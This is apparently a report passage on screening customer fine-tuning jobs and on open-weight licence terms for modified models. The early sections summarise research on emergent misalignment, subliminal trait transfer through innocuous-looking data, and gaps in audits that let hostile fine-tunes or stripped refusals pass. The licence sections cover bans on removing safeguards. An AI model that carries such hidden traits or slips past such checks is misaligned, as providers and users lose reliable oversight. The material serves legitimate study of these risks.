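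A scan for violence, sexual content and hate is not designed to catch insecure code in a training file. A security scanner would find the flaws, but it could not tell whether the file was dangerous. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that misalignment did not arise when Betley and colleagues used secure code, or when they framed the insecure code as educational. Flawed code can therefore produce a hostile model or an ordinary one, depending on the apparent reason for the flaws.

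Testing the finished model is more likely to detect the problem, because everyday questions elicit the bad answers. At GPT-4o's rate, 100 such questions would produce about 20 bad answers. Open-weight models show the effect much less often. Drake and Eberstadt repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and found misalignment in 6.6% of the coherent answers, close to the 4.7% Betley and colleagues reported for the same model. A provider that accepts a few bad answers in its test might approve such a model.

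The training method also affects how often a tuned model gives misaligned answers. Drake and Eberstadt trained the general-purpose version of the same Qwen model on the insecure code, and 3.4% of its answers were misaligned when they trained a LoRA adapter, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning. But a model they fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers about 24% of the time, so full fine-tuning does not reliably prevent the problem. These results come from one family of models, and some rest on a single training run. They are still relevant to hosted services because Azure trains adapters.

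Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found another limit in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They searched a million web documents for the stories about villains and domination that seemed to be behind the misaligned behaviour, and fine-tuned models on those stories. The human-written texts did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but synthetic instruction-response pairs based on the same content did. The second result matters more for a fine-tuning service, because customers normally upload pairs of that form.

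### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, used training examples in which even a careful reader would find nothing wrong, unlike those in emergent misalignment. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything besides properly formatted numbers, and fine-tuned a student model, a fresh copy of the same base model, on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's. They also tested misaligned teachers, and used code and written-out reasoning as training data in place of numbers.

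Other researchers have reproduced the effect, although unevenly. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, found it in Alibaba's Qwen and, more weakly, in Google's Gemma, but saw almost none in a Mistral model. In their most extreme case, a Qwen student whose teacher had been instructed to favour Donald Trump mentioned him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on ordinary numbers. For some animals, though, the training made Qwen less likely to name the intended animal. The researchers could not repeat the original experiments on GPT-4.1 because they no longer had access to OpenAI's fine-tuning.

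A simple classifier trained to tell a biased teacher's numbers from ordinary ones scored 0.53, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A scan of individual examples would presumably do no better.

In some models, the signal may lie in how often each number comes first across a biased teacher's lists. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted these frequencies and built new lists from numbers drawn at random to match them. In Pythia, a family of small research models, training on the new lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect. A statistical check of the whole file might therefore detect a signal that no check of single examples could. In OLMo, another research family, the new lists kept only 5% to 36%, so the frequencies cannot fully explain the effect.

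Researchers disagree about whether the teacher and student must start from the same initial weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must, because only then do the same number patterns correspond to the same preference in each model. Tang and colleagues found transfer without that condition, but it was much weaker. Among the Pythia students that ended up with a stronger preference than every control, the median gain was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and 0.8 points when they differed in both initial weights and the order of their training data. A shared base therefore makes transfer much stronger, even if it may not be strictly required. Shared bases are also normal on hosted services, where thousands of customers tune the same few models.

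Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning increased and then decreased as they made the adapter larger, and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues observed it with full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model, so the title is probably too strong.

Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The training used Qwen's usual system prompt (a standing instruction placed before each conversation). The trained model named wolves about 50% of the time under that prompt and 13% under an empty one, compared with 9% before the training. A provider that tests a tuned model under a different system prompt from the customer's could miss most of such a trait.

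Hostile customers seem unlikely to use subliminal learning much, because they would first need a misaligned teacher built on the same base. Egler and colleagues included one model tuned this way, and their agent caught it less often than any other. Accidental transfer is easier to imagine. The insurer might use its old email sorter to write training examples for the new one and pass on a bias nobody had noticed.

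### Checks inside the model

A provider that keeps the weights can compare the internal signals of the tuned model with those of the original, which no outside tester can do. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tested this comparison on 33 tuned models. An agent that received the differences, but not the training data, identified the broad aim of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models. For one of the 33, a student model from Cloud and colleagues trained only on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for cats, the comparison produced words such as "cat" and "kitty". These traces are strong when all the training data concern one narrow subject, but more varied data mostly remove them.

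Such signals might also reveal small amounts of bad data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies an internal "toxic persona" signal that rises when as little as 5% of the training data is incorrect. In *CANARY*, Parekh (2026), of the software company Intuit, claims perfect detection when 1% of the data is harmful, although bad answers first appeared in the model's output at 7.5%. This evidence is weak because Parekh tested only models of roughly 0.5 to 2 billion weights, only on harmful medical advice, and ran the main 1% test on the smallest model. The proposed alarm threshold also allows a false-alarm rate of up to 2.5%, or about 250 false alarms in the example above.

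### The case for screening anyway

Supporters of screening can accept that some determined customers will get past it, because most of the people it stops are not determined. Some customers upload openly abusive material to see what happens, and a simple scan is enough to catch it. Others weaken a model's refusals by accident and would want to know. A customer who intends harm and gets past the scan has spent time and skill on a job that may still fail the test of the tuned model. How much this deters anyone is unknown, because providers do not publish how many jobs they refuse or what the refused customers do next.

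The provider's controls on live requests still apply after a fine-tuning job passes screening. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern models in use, points out that a fine-tuner cannot change a separate moderation filter, per-account limits or the provider's power to suspend accounts. Training can remove a model's own refusals, but it cannot switch off a filter that runs on a different system. Egler and colleagues left this kind of monitoring out of their study, so their 56.2% detection rate applies only to one check before release, not to a whole service.

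An account also lets the provider link a customer's repeated attempts. Suppose a customer submits a hostile job three times and each audit has an independent 56.2% chance of catching it. The job would get through at least once about 82% of the time, but the auditor would flag it at least once about 92% of the time. A provider that records flags could then have a person review the account before releasing any of the models. Real attempts would not be independent, and a banned customer may come back under another name. Microsoft could build such a record from the verdicts Azure already keeps by counting each customer's failures.

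## What open-weight licences require of modified models

Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model on their own machine faces no screening, so the developer influences them mainly through the licence. A few licence clauses forbid certain variants altogether, but most limit only how people label, sell or use a variant after they have made it.

Meta splits its terms for Llama between a licence and an acceptable use policy, which the licence incorporates. Examples are the *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) and the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025). The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its language model *Kimi-K3* in July 2026 with a much shorter licence. The *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) from Thinking Machines Lab, the company behind Tinker, covers the company's model weights. The 2024 version of Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev] Non-Commercial License* covers an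 image generator. The permissive *OpenMDW License Agreement, version 1.0* lets people deal in a model "without restriction".

Meta released the language model Muse Spark Open in October 2026 under a new Muse Model License. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the licence only as having "limited commercial terms". Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* gives more detail. A dash marks a point that neither source mentions.

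| Clause | Llama | Kimi K3 | Muse Spark Open | Thinking Machines | FLUX.1 dev | OpenMDW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of a variant | starts with "Llama" | free | — | free | must not seem official | free |
| Notice or credit | licence, notice file, "Built with Llama" | notice; on-screen credit in very large products | — | known risks, to end users | licence, notice, statement of changes | notice |
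| Use restrictions | long list | illegal use | — | long list | commercial, military, surveillance, biometric and illegal use | none |
| Removing safeguards | forbidden if intentional | no rule | — | forbidden, perhaps only for banned purposes | forbidden | no rule |
| Size or revenue limit | 700 million monthly users | $20 million a year, for sellers of access | $20 million a year, for sellers of access | none | none, but all commercial use needs a separate licence | none |
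| Territorial limit | no EU rights to multimodal models | none | — | sanctions law | sanctioned countries | none |
| Later changes to terms | use policy kept on a web page | no provision | — | by the company alone, at any time | only if both sides sign | no provision |

### Names and notices

Meta's naming rule applies only to people who use Llama to train or improve a model and then distribute the result. They must put the word Llama "at the beginning of any such AI model name". A hobbyist who fine-tuned a model on Korean recipes could publish it as Llama-Korean-Chef, but not as Korean-Chef-Llama. The rule advertises Meta's product and helps people trace where a variant came from. Under the licence, any goodwill from the name belongs to Meta.

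Distributors of Llama variants must also supply a copy of the licence, keep a standard notice in a text file, and "prominently display" the words "Built with Llama". According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the first few sentences of an "about" page count as prominent, but a footnote to a four-page article does not. Moonshot AI asks most developers who modify Kimi K3 only to keep its copyright and permission notice. A product must show the name "Kimi K3" on screen only if it has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.

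Black Forest Labs' licence requires anyone who modifies the model to state that they have changed it, and forbids them from implying that the variant "is an official product of the Company". Uploading a fine-tune as "FLUX official update" would therefore breach the licence.

None of these duties prevents anyone from making a variant, and a model stripped of its refusals can still carry the required name and notices. Thinking Machines comes closer to a safety rule by requiring anyone who builds a product on its models to disclose "any known material limitations or risks" to users, and Meta's Llama 4 policy contains a similar duty. A company that knows its fine-tune refuses less than the original would have to warn its customers, but one that never tested the fine-tune would have nothing to disclose, which gives companies a slight incentive not to test.

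### Use restrictions

The purposes Meta forbids for Llama 4 include "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", as well as fraud, malware and the operation of critical infrastructure. The infrastructure ban also applies to some respectable users. In Meta's example, an electric company may not use Llama to manage the city of Burlington's grid.

The lists differ in ways that affect ordinary businesses. Thinking Machines forbids automated decisions that affect a person's rights, including decisions about insurance. The insurer from the earlier example could use a Thinking Machines model to sort its emails, but not to reject claims without a human decision. Black Forest Labs forbids surveillance and research related to it. Moonshot AI has no list and requires only that use "comply with applicable laws and regulations", so a defence contractor that could not use Llama 4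 could use Kimi K3 wherever the law allowed.

These restrictions also apply to modified versions of the model. Thinking Machines applies its policy to "any modified version", and Black Forest Labs applies its restrictions to any derivative a person creates. But the restrictions mostly govern what people do with a variant once it exists. The same chemistry fine-tune can be permissible in a university laboratory and a breach if someone uses it to make a weapon, so inspecting the weights would not reveal the breach. Meta says it has no access to the inputs or outputs of a downloaded model, so it would normally learn of such a breach from a victim, a journalist or the user's own advertising.

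A use restriction can effectively ban a modified model that has only one plausible purpose. For example, someone who fine-tunes a Thinking Machines model only on phishing emails is facilitating fraud as soon as training begins, even if no one sends the emails.

The FLUX licence goes further and forbids most commercial modification. People may create and share derivatives "solely for your Non-Commercial Purposes", and a company may test the model but not put it into production. A business that wants a custom image generator for its customers must ask Black Forest Labs for another licence, possibly for a fee. This probably stops some companies from making commercial variants, or at least leads them to use another base model.

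Black Forest Labs' licence for FLUX is less clear about what counts as a breach. One clause allows people to use the images the model generates "for any purpose (including for commercial purposes)" unless the licence expressly prohibits it. Other clauses treat a use as non-commercial only if the user receives no payment from the model or its output, and forbid commercial use of data the model produces. An illustrator who fine-tuned FLUX on her own drawings and sold the resulting images could rely on the first clause, and Black Forest Labs could rely on the others.

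### RAIL

Lists of forbidden uses became common in open-weight releases through the Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL. In 2022, BigScience, an international research collaboration, released its language model BLOOM under one. These licences were meant to keep the broad permissions of open-source software while giving the developer grounds to act against particular misuses.

ByteDance's April 2024 licence for its models based on Stable Diffusion belongs to this family. ByteDance explains in the preamble that it took the grant of rights from permissive open-source licences and added use restrictions so it could enforce the licence if someone misused the model.

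The word "Open" in the name of an Open RAIL-M licence means that the licence does not restrict commercial use. SIL International, an organisation that works on minority languages, wanted to release models of indigenous languages without exposing their speakers to harmful uses. It based its *RAIL-M License* on the Open RAIL-M licences but left "Open" out of the name because it restricted commercial use. The FLUX licence would not qualify as open by this test either.

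### Passing the terms on

RAIL licences include a pass-through clause so that a modifier cannot avoid a use restriction by giving the variant to someone else without it. ByteDance lets people release derivatives on other terms, but those terms must include "the same use-based restrictions as the ones in the original license". It also counts access through an API as distribution, so a company that keeps its modified weights on its own server and sells only the outputs must still impose the restrictions. Black Forest Labs defines distribution more narrowly, as making a copy of the model available.

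The FLUX licence passes its terms on differently, because modifiers have no right to sublicense the model. They must give recipients a copy of the licence and explain that their rights are "directly granted by Company". Suppose Ana fine-tunes FLUX and sends the result to Ben, who merges it with another variant and sends the merge to Chen. Chen's permission to use the FLUX weights comes from Black Forest Labs, which could withdraw it without involving Ana or Ben.

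Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 allows sublicensing, but its notice must accompany every copy, and it defines the licensee as anyone who obtains a copy. The revenue clause therefore applies to companies that download a third party's fine-tune as well as those that download the original model.

A typical breach is to upload a FLUX fine-tune marked as Apache 2.0. The next person may then sell it without knowing that Black Forest Labs forbids this. A modifier can avoid this problem by copying the original model's licence label. For example, Unsloth AI's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, a quantized copy of Meta's model, is labelled with the Muse Model License.

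Pass-through clauses make limits accumulate across variants, though they don't create new ones. Black Forest Labs allows modifiers to add terms to a derivative as long as these do not restrict the original model. If Ben merges Ana's fine-tune with one by Dina, he may have to comply with terms set by Black Forest Labs, Ana and Dina. Someone who merges a dozen variants would have many sets of terms to read.

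### Bans on removing safeguards

Meta's policy for Llama 4 forbids any action to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". This clause comes closest, of those discussed here, to banning a dangerous kind of variant. A person who fine-tunes Llama 4 to stop refusing dangerous requests breaks the policy once the training succeeds, even if nobody ever asks the model for anything harmful.

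Meta's terms for Llama 4 ban only "intentionally" removing safeguards, which protects people who do so by accident. Stanford HAI found that even harmless training data could weaken the refusals of older models. The ban has no exception for research, so someone who strips Llama 4's refusals to study how they fail needs Meta's consent. Meta invites researchers to write in if its terms prohibit their work, and it decides case by case.

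Thinking Machines' version leaves unclear whether removing safeguards is always a breach. Users must not attempt to "circumvent, disable, or remove measures implemented in the Model Materials", but the sentence ends with a reference to conduct or content that the policy prohibits. If that ending applies to the whole sentence, a researcher may remove the safeguards for a permitted purpose. If it applies only to the later part, removing them is a breach whatever the purpose.

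This kind of breach is easier to detect than private misuse, because anyone who downloads a published variant can ask it a few dangerous questions and compare its answers with the original model's. Intent is harder to establish, though advertising a model as "uncensored" is strong evidence of it.

The Kimi K3 licence, which covers the largest model in the table, contains no such ban. Someone could remove the model's refusals and publish the result with Moonshot AI's notice without breaching any term, provided no law forbade it. The licence therefore barely addresses the main safety reason for controlling variants.

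### The $20 million clauses

Early size thresholds were much higher. Under the Llama 3.2 licence, a company needs separate permission if it and its affiliates had "greater than 700 million monthly active users" in the month before the model's release. A company that passes the threshold later does not need permission for that version. Fortune's *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print* (2023) named Snapchat, with 750 million users, and TikTok, with a projected 834 million, among those the same threshold in the Llama 2 licence would exclude. A Gartner analyst told Fortune that the clause seemed designed to keep large competitors from benefiting from Meta's work.

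Moonshot AI requires some companies to make a separate agreement before using Kimi K3 or its derivatives "for any commercial purpose". The clause applies to any company that runs a "Model as a Service" business and, together with its affiliates, has more than $20 million in revenue from any source over any consecutive 12 months. Such a business gives others access to a model, or to fine-tuning, in a way that lets them meaningfully control the inputs, parameters or training data.

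| Hypothetical company | Group's yearly revenue | Needs an agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up selling API access to its own K3 fine-tune | $5 million | no |
| The same start-up after a large company buys it | $500 million | yes |
| Cloud company with only $1 million of revenue from model access | $50 million | yes |
| App maker with a writing assistant built on K3 | $50 million | no, the model is part of a feature |
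| Gateway that forwards requests to other companies' servers | $50 million | no, it only relays them |
| Insurer sorting its own emails | $1 billion | no, it does not sell access |

The cloud company still needs the agreement if it closes its K3 service to outsiders and puts the model in a consumer app, because it still runs a model-access business and the app is a commercial use. It does not need the agreement to use K3 internally, as long as no outsider receives the model, its outputs or its capabilities. Customers who reach K3 through Moonshot AI's own products or certified partners are also exempt.

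Meta's clause for Muse Spark Open appears to be similar. According to Financial Express, a group with more than $20 million in gross revenue in the previous 12 months must notify Meta and sign a commercial agreement before offering the model or "derivative outputs" through an API or as a service. As described, this is narrower than Moonshot AI's clause, which covers all commercial use by the companies it applies to. Individuals, academic researchers and early-stage start-ups can use the model without paying.

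Both clauses target companies that can take customers away from the developer. After Moonshot AI pays to train Kimi K3, a hosting company can download the weights and sell access to the same model. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven providers selling the model through the marketplace OpenRouter around the time of the release, most at Moonshot AI's own prices. He doesn't say which had agreements. Hobbyists who adapt the model cost Moonshot AI little and may help make it popular.

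Hosting companies are also much easier to find and charge than individual modifiers, because they advertise their models and have revenue. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights in a 1.56-terabyte file, so most customers will need a host. Muse Spark Open is smaller, but running it at home still takes two high-end Mac Studio computers. Agreements with a few dozen hosts could cover most of the commercial demand for either model.

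The clauses work poorly as safety measures because they depend on a seller's revenue, not on how the model has been modified. A host with $5 million in revenue can sell a K3 variant without refusals, while a large and careful competitor needs permission to sell an unmodified copy. The clauses could still limit which variants exist, because Moonshot AI's definition includes the sale of fine-tuning, and few people can fine-tune a model of this size on their own hardware. If a service such as Tinker wanted to offer K3 and had enough revenue, it would have to negotiate first, and Moonshot AI could refuse or insist that it screen its customers' jobs. For the largest models, a clause restricting sales might therefore prevent more variants than a ban on removing safeguards would, though Moonshot AI has not given this as a purpose.

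### Limits by territory

Meta withholds the licence for Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people who live in the European Union and companies with their "principal place of business" there. The same exclusion applies to multimodal models in Llama 3.2 and 3.3. Meta gives no reason in its policy, but it probably wants to limit its exposure to European regulation.

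An engineer in Lyon who fine-tunes Llama 4 at home to read old handwriting does not have Meta's permission to do so. If she works for a company based in Boston, Meta allows her to make the same variant at the same desk as part of her job, and the company may sell the finished product in France. However, a French subsidiary of the company may not help develop or distribute it. The clause limits who can make a variant but has little effect on which variants Europeans use.

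Black Forest Labs bars people in comprehensively sanctioned countries from downloading or using its model and from disguising their location. Thinking Machines refers more generally to sanctions and export law. These terms mainly repeat duties that many users would already have.

### New terms and termination

Thinking Machines reserves the right to change the rules after people have built on its models. The clause begins, "We may update this Model AUP at any time", and anyone who continues to use the model accepts the new version. This lets the company respond to forms of misuse it did not foresee, but a modifier could breach the policy just by continuing to run a fine-tune for a purpose the company has newly forbidden. Thinking Machines promises reasonable efforts to announce material changes, but it may have no way to contact someone who obtained a modified model from a third party.

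Meta's Llama licence incorporates a use policy at a web address, and the Llama 4 policy refers readers to that address for the most recent copy. Meta could revise the page, but it is unclear whether a revision would bind earlier users, because the licence does not expressly say so. Black Forest Labs needs the user's signature to change its terms, but this gives modifiers limited protection because the company can end the licence at any time by giving notice, even if the user has done nothing wrong.

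The FLUX licence also ends automatically on any breach, and the user must then stop using the model and all derivatives. Meta may terminate the Llama 3.2 licence after a breach, and the user must then "delete and cease use of the Llama Materials". This wording does not clearly cover adapters. Modifiers own their changes to Llama, and an adapter contains none of Meta's weights, so a modifier could argue that they may keep the adapter if they delete the base model.

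Some licences can end for reasons unrelated to how people modify the model. A newspaper that uses Llama 3.2 loses its licence if it sues Meta claiming that the model infringes its copyright, and Black Forest Labs has a similar rule. ByteDance's RAIL licence is more generous because its copyright grant is irrevocable, subject to the use restrictions.

Terminating the licence ends the holder's permission to keep a variant, but the variant still works until the holder chooses to comply. By contrast, when OpenAI retires a base model, the variants built on it stop working.

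### Are the terms getting looser?

Meta used to ban training other models on Llama's outputs, but from Llama 3.1 onwards it has allowed this with attribution. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from its Muse model, under the much more permissive Apache 2.0 licence (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026).

Two months later Meta released Muse Spark Open, which is about 27 times as large, with the $20 million clause. The difference in licence terms probably has more to do with size, because a person can run Muse Glimmer on a powerful personal computer, which leaves Meta less hosting income to protect. A general change of attitude towards openness is unlikely to explain it, since the two releases were so close together.

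Moonshot AI's terms became stricter over the same period. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the permissive MIT licence, adding only a requirement that very large products display an on-screen credit. Willison points out that a year later, with K3, the company added the revenue clause and stopped calling the licence "modified MIT". He praises it for calling the model "open weight" rather than "open source".

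DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, is the main counterexample. Financial Express reports that it distributes its frontier models under permissive terms such as the MIT licence, without a revenue ceiling. Two companies are too few to show that the largest models generally carry such a clause. Long lists of forbidden uses also persist, as in Thinking Machines' July 2026 policy.

The Llama licence requires anyone who modifies a model to follow a naming rule, avoid a list of forbidden uses and leave its safeguards in place. Under the Kimi K3 licence, a person can fine-tune a much larger model for any lawful purpose, give it any name and publish it with a short notice. Its new restrictions apply when a company with substantial revenue sells access.

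## Which changed models count as derivatives

Duties such as Meta's naming rule bind the maker of a variant only if the licence covers that variant, usually as a "derivative". Licences define "derivative" differently. *They've Stolen My GPL-Licensed Model!* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from two open-source software licences that people also apply to models. Offering a program as an online service can count as distributing a derivative under the AGPL, while the GPL has no rule for it. European Union law has a separate test based on how much computing a change took, which almost no fine-tune meets.

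### Five hard cases

The Apache 2.0 licence matters most in practice because it is the most popular on Hugging Face, where the analyst firm RedMonk (2026) found it on about 2.5 times as many projects as MIT, the next most popular. Apache defines a derivative as a work based on the original whose changes amount to "an original work of authorship", and it excludes anything that stays separable from the original. Meta's Llama licences permit "derivative works" and modifications without defining either. The broadest wording comes from ModelGo, a family of model licences that Duan's team drafted with a law firm. One of them, the National University of Singapore's *ModelGo Attribution-NonCommercial-OpenSource License 2.0 (MG-BY-NC-OS-2.0)*, covers all improvements and modifications to the model "or any part thereof", as well as models trained on its outputs.

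The table applies these definitions to five kinds of variant. Several entries are interpretations, because the licences do not mention the case.

| Variant | Apache 2.0 | Llama 3.1 and later | ModelGo BY-NC-OS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tune | yes, if the changes count as authorship | yes | yes |
| Adapter without its base | probably not | unclear | probably |
| Quantized copy | a copy, if not a derivative | a copy or a modification | yes |
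| Merge with a 5% parent | probably, no minimum share | probably, no minimum share | yes |
| Model trained only on outputs | no rule | naming duty in any case | yes |

A full fine-tune is the easiest case to count as a derivative because the new file contains the whole model in altered form. The one doubt under the Apache license is whether the changes are anyone's authorship, since a training program computed the new weights. This is part of the larger question of whether copyright protects weights at all.

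Adapters are harder to classify. An adapter contains none of the base model's weights and sits in a separate file, so it fits Apache's exclusion for separable works quite well. But training computes all the adapter's weights by running the base model, and the adapter is useless without that model. Llama's naming rule applies to an "AI model", and an adapter alone is arguably not one. Merging the adapter into the base model and saving the result removes the doubt, but the person who does this may not have made the adapter. Because adapters are the most common labelled type of variant on Hugging Face, this gap affects more variants than any other in the table, except possibly distillation.

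Whether a quantized copy counts as a derivative makes little practical difference. It may not be one under the Apache licence, because rounding each weight to fewer digits takes no creative choice. In that case it is a copy in another format, and the duty to include the licence still applies.

Now suppose someone merges two fine-tunes of the same base, giving the first a share of 95% and the second 5%. If a particular weight is 0.200 in the base, 0.240 in the first fine-tune and 0.300 in the second, the merged weight is:

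0.200 + 0.95 × 0.040 + 0.05 × 0.100 = 0.243

The second parent contributed 0.005 of this. None of the three licences sets a minimum share for a parent to count, and ModelGo's reference to "any part" suggests that even 5% is enough. A percentage threshold would also be a poor measure of influence, because equal shares of the two parents would have had different effects. The second fine-tune changed this weight by 0.100 and the first by only 0.040.

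### A merge of three Llama fine-tunes

Dora wants to merge three fine-tunes of Meta's Llama 3.2 with equal weight. Llama-Recipes carries the correct Llama licence. QuickMail's maker labelled it Apache 2.0 and didn't mention Meta. Llama-Verse is under CC BY-NC 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use.

Duan and colleagues describe MixLoRA, which was released under Apache 2.0 although its makers fine-tuned Llama 2 on a dataset whose licence forbids commercial use. Duan and colleagues also counted 9,730 models on Hugging Face in May 2025 under CC BY-NC 4.0, a licence Creative Commons wrote for works such as texts and music.

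| Duty on Dora | Who imposes it | Does it apply to the merge? |
|---|---|---|
| Start the name with "Llama" | Meta | yes, although QuickMail ignores it |
| Include the Llama licence and notice, display "Built with Llama" | Meta | yes, once for all three parents |
| Follow Meta's use policy | Meta | yes |
| Include the Apache licence and notices, state changes | QuickMail's maker | yes, for that maker's own changes |
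| Credit the maker and indicate changes | Llama-Verse's maker | yes |
| No commercial use | Llama-Verse's maker | yes, for the whole merge |

QuickMail's maker could license only their own changes, so the Apache label does not release Dora from Meta's terms. If she had used QuickMail alone, she might have broken the naming rule without knowing that Meta was involved, but the names of the other two parent models should make her suspicious.

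Most of these duties are cumulative. The Apache and Meta licenses both allow Dora to sell her model but don't require her to, so she can comply with all the licenses by giving it away. Llama-Verse's license therefore determines whether she can sell the whole merge, although Llama-Verse makes up only a third of the weight. The same would be true at 5%.

Meta's use policy may still conflict with Llama-Verse's Creative Commons licence. Creative Commons licences restrict the extra terms people may add when they pass on the licensed work, and Meta's policy is a long list of extra terms. Llama-Verse's maker created this problem by putting Meta's weights under a licence that Meta had not agreed to, and Dora cannot fix it. If Llama-Verse were under the GPL, Dora would have to release the whole merge under the GPL with no further restrictions, while Meta would require her to keep its restrictions.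 She could not publish the merge without breaching one of the two licences.

Her simplest solution is to leave Llama-Verse out. Even if she has already made the merge, she can subtract Llama-Verse's contribution, because she knows its weights and its share of the merge. Apart from rounding errors, the result is the model she would have got from the base and the other two parents. Someone who downloaded only the finished merge would first have to find out what was in it.

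### Checking a chain of licences automatically

Duan and colleagues (ICML 2025) sorted licensing problems into three kinds: licences unsuited to models, clashes over licences that must spread to later versions, and conflicts between terms. Their program for finding these problems, MG Analyzer, needs a description of each step in a project, such as "train" or "combine". It classifies the step by how much of the original remains in the result, determines which licence should cover that result, and lists notices, warnings and errors.

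In one test, Duan and colleagues described a developer who combines two models and sells either access to the combination or the data it generates. They varied the licences and, in some versions, used only one model.

| Licences of the models | Selling access | Selling generated data |
|---|---|---|
| AGPL and GPL | must disclose source | no such duty |
| AGPL, one unmodified model | no such duty | no such duty |
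| Two non-commercial Creative Commons licences | forbidden | not forbidden |
| ModelGo non-commercial licence, one model | forbidden | forbidden |

A developer who chose the AGPL or Creative Commons to keep a model open or non-commercial would probably not expect the data it generates to fall outside those terms. A buyer could then train a new model on that data. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues instead that open-source licences are generally meant to carry through to later stages, including outputs and distilled models. The analyzer's result is more convincing for the AGPL and Creative Commons, because it is based on the fact that those licences have no rule about generated material.

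These results come from rules that Duan and colleagues wrote, and no court has confirmed their readings. They also had an interest in the outcome because they wrote the ModelGo licences. On the 4-point clarity scale they designed, every ModelGo licence scored 4, while Apache and Llama 3.1 each scored 2.5. But OpenRAIL-M, which other people wrote, also scored 4, so the scale does not reward only the ModelGo licences.

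The analyzer also examined a real chain of models based on SmolLM, a small language model, and reported six notices and six warnings. One model in the chain was a version of SmolLM fine-tuned on everyday conversations generated with Llama 3.1. Both the conversations and the fine-tuned model were released under Apache 2.0. The analyzer warned that Meta's use restrictions might still apply, although the documentation for both releases omits them.

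Duan and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers could disagree about this warning, because the fine-tuning used text generated by Llama but did not modify Llama itself. The analyzer is designed to find every possible risk, so it reports doubtful cases like this one. It also depends on an accurate description of how the model was built. Dora could use it to check her merge, but it would miss the Meta terms that apply to QuickMail if she relied on the Apache label and did not know about the base model.

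### Models trained on another model's outputs

Meta's early Llama licenses banned using Llama's outputs to train other models, so training a student model on them was a breach whether or not the student counted as a derivative. Meta lifted the ban with Llama 3.1, but anyone who distributes such a student must include "Llama" in its name, even if it contains no Llama weights.

The name of SmolLM-360M-Instruct, the model fine-tuned on Llama's conversations, does not begin with "Llama". MG Analyzer did not report this because it does not check names. It is also doubtful whether the naming duty applies to someone who only downloaded the conversations from another person.

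Duan (2025), in *Pre-Advice for ModelGo Licenses Review*, wanted open-source developers to have some protection of this kind. He called it unfair that Llama 2's owner could forbid others to learn from the model's outputs, while a company could distil an open-source model into a proprietary one without even giving credit. He submitted ModelGo licences to the Open Source Initiative, which approves licences that meet its definition of open source.

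After the reviewers objected, Duan revised the licences in stages. By June 2025, according to *[2nd Resubmission] ModelGo Attribution License, Version 2.0*, he had removed the restrictions on outputs and limited distilled derivatives to models made "in order to replicate" or approximate the original's behaviour. A developer who used a few thousand generated sentences for some other purpose would not have created a derivative under that limit, but whether a model counted now depended on intent. In December, Duan removed distilled models from the definition entirely in his third resubmission of the two simplest licences. The same distilled model can therefore be a derivative under ModelGo's non-commercial licence but not under its simplest ones.

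In *Distillation and OSS Licensing*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, one participant compared a licence that controls outputs to a drawing program that claims rights over every picture its users make, which nobody would accept as open source. Another replied that the clause could cover only a new model that imitates the original, and only if its maker had downloaded the original and agreed to the licence. This is a reasonable reply, but it leaves a large gap, because someone who collects the model's answers through another company's API or from public web pages may never have seen the licence. The second participant also doubted that the clause would deter many people, because proving that one model came from another is expensive.

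The question was still open in April 2026, when Berkus urged the reviewers to settle it (*Output derivatives clause*, 2026). He thought they might conclude that such clauses were impossible because copyright on model output is limited. The permissive OpenMDW licence avoids the problem by placing no conditions on outputs.

A company that keeps its weights private has no public licence in which to define derivatives, but it can use its terms of service to forbid customers to train competing models on its model's outputs. This ban applies to anyone who opens an account, regardless of how copyright law treats the resulting model. It doesn't directly apply to people who later download that model, because they have no agreement with the company.

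In the largest current dispute of this kind, Anthropic and US government officials have accused Moonshot AI of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of American models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, as The Indian Express reported after Moonshot AI released the weights in July 2026. The officials distinguish ordinary distillation from large-scale extraction, which they regard as theft of intellectual property. The report includes no evidence for the accusation and no reply from Moonshot AI, so readers can't judge from it whether the accusation is true. If it is, Moonshot AI may have broken Anthropic's terms, but K3 would still contain none of Claude's weights. Somebody who fine-tunes K3 would have to follow Moonshot AI's licence but would have no contract with Anthropic to break.

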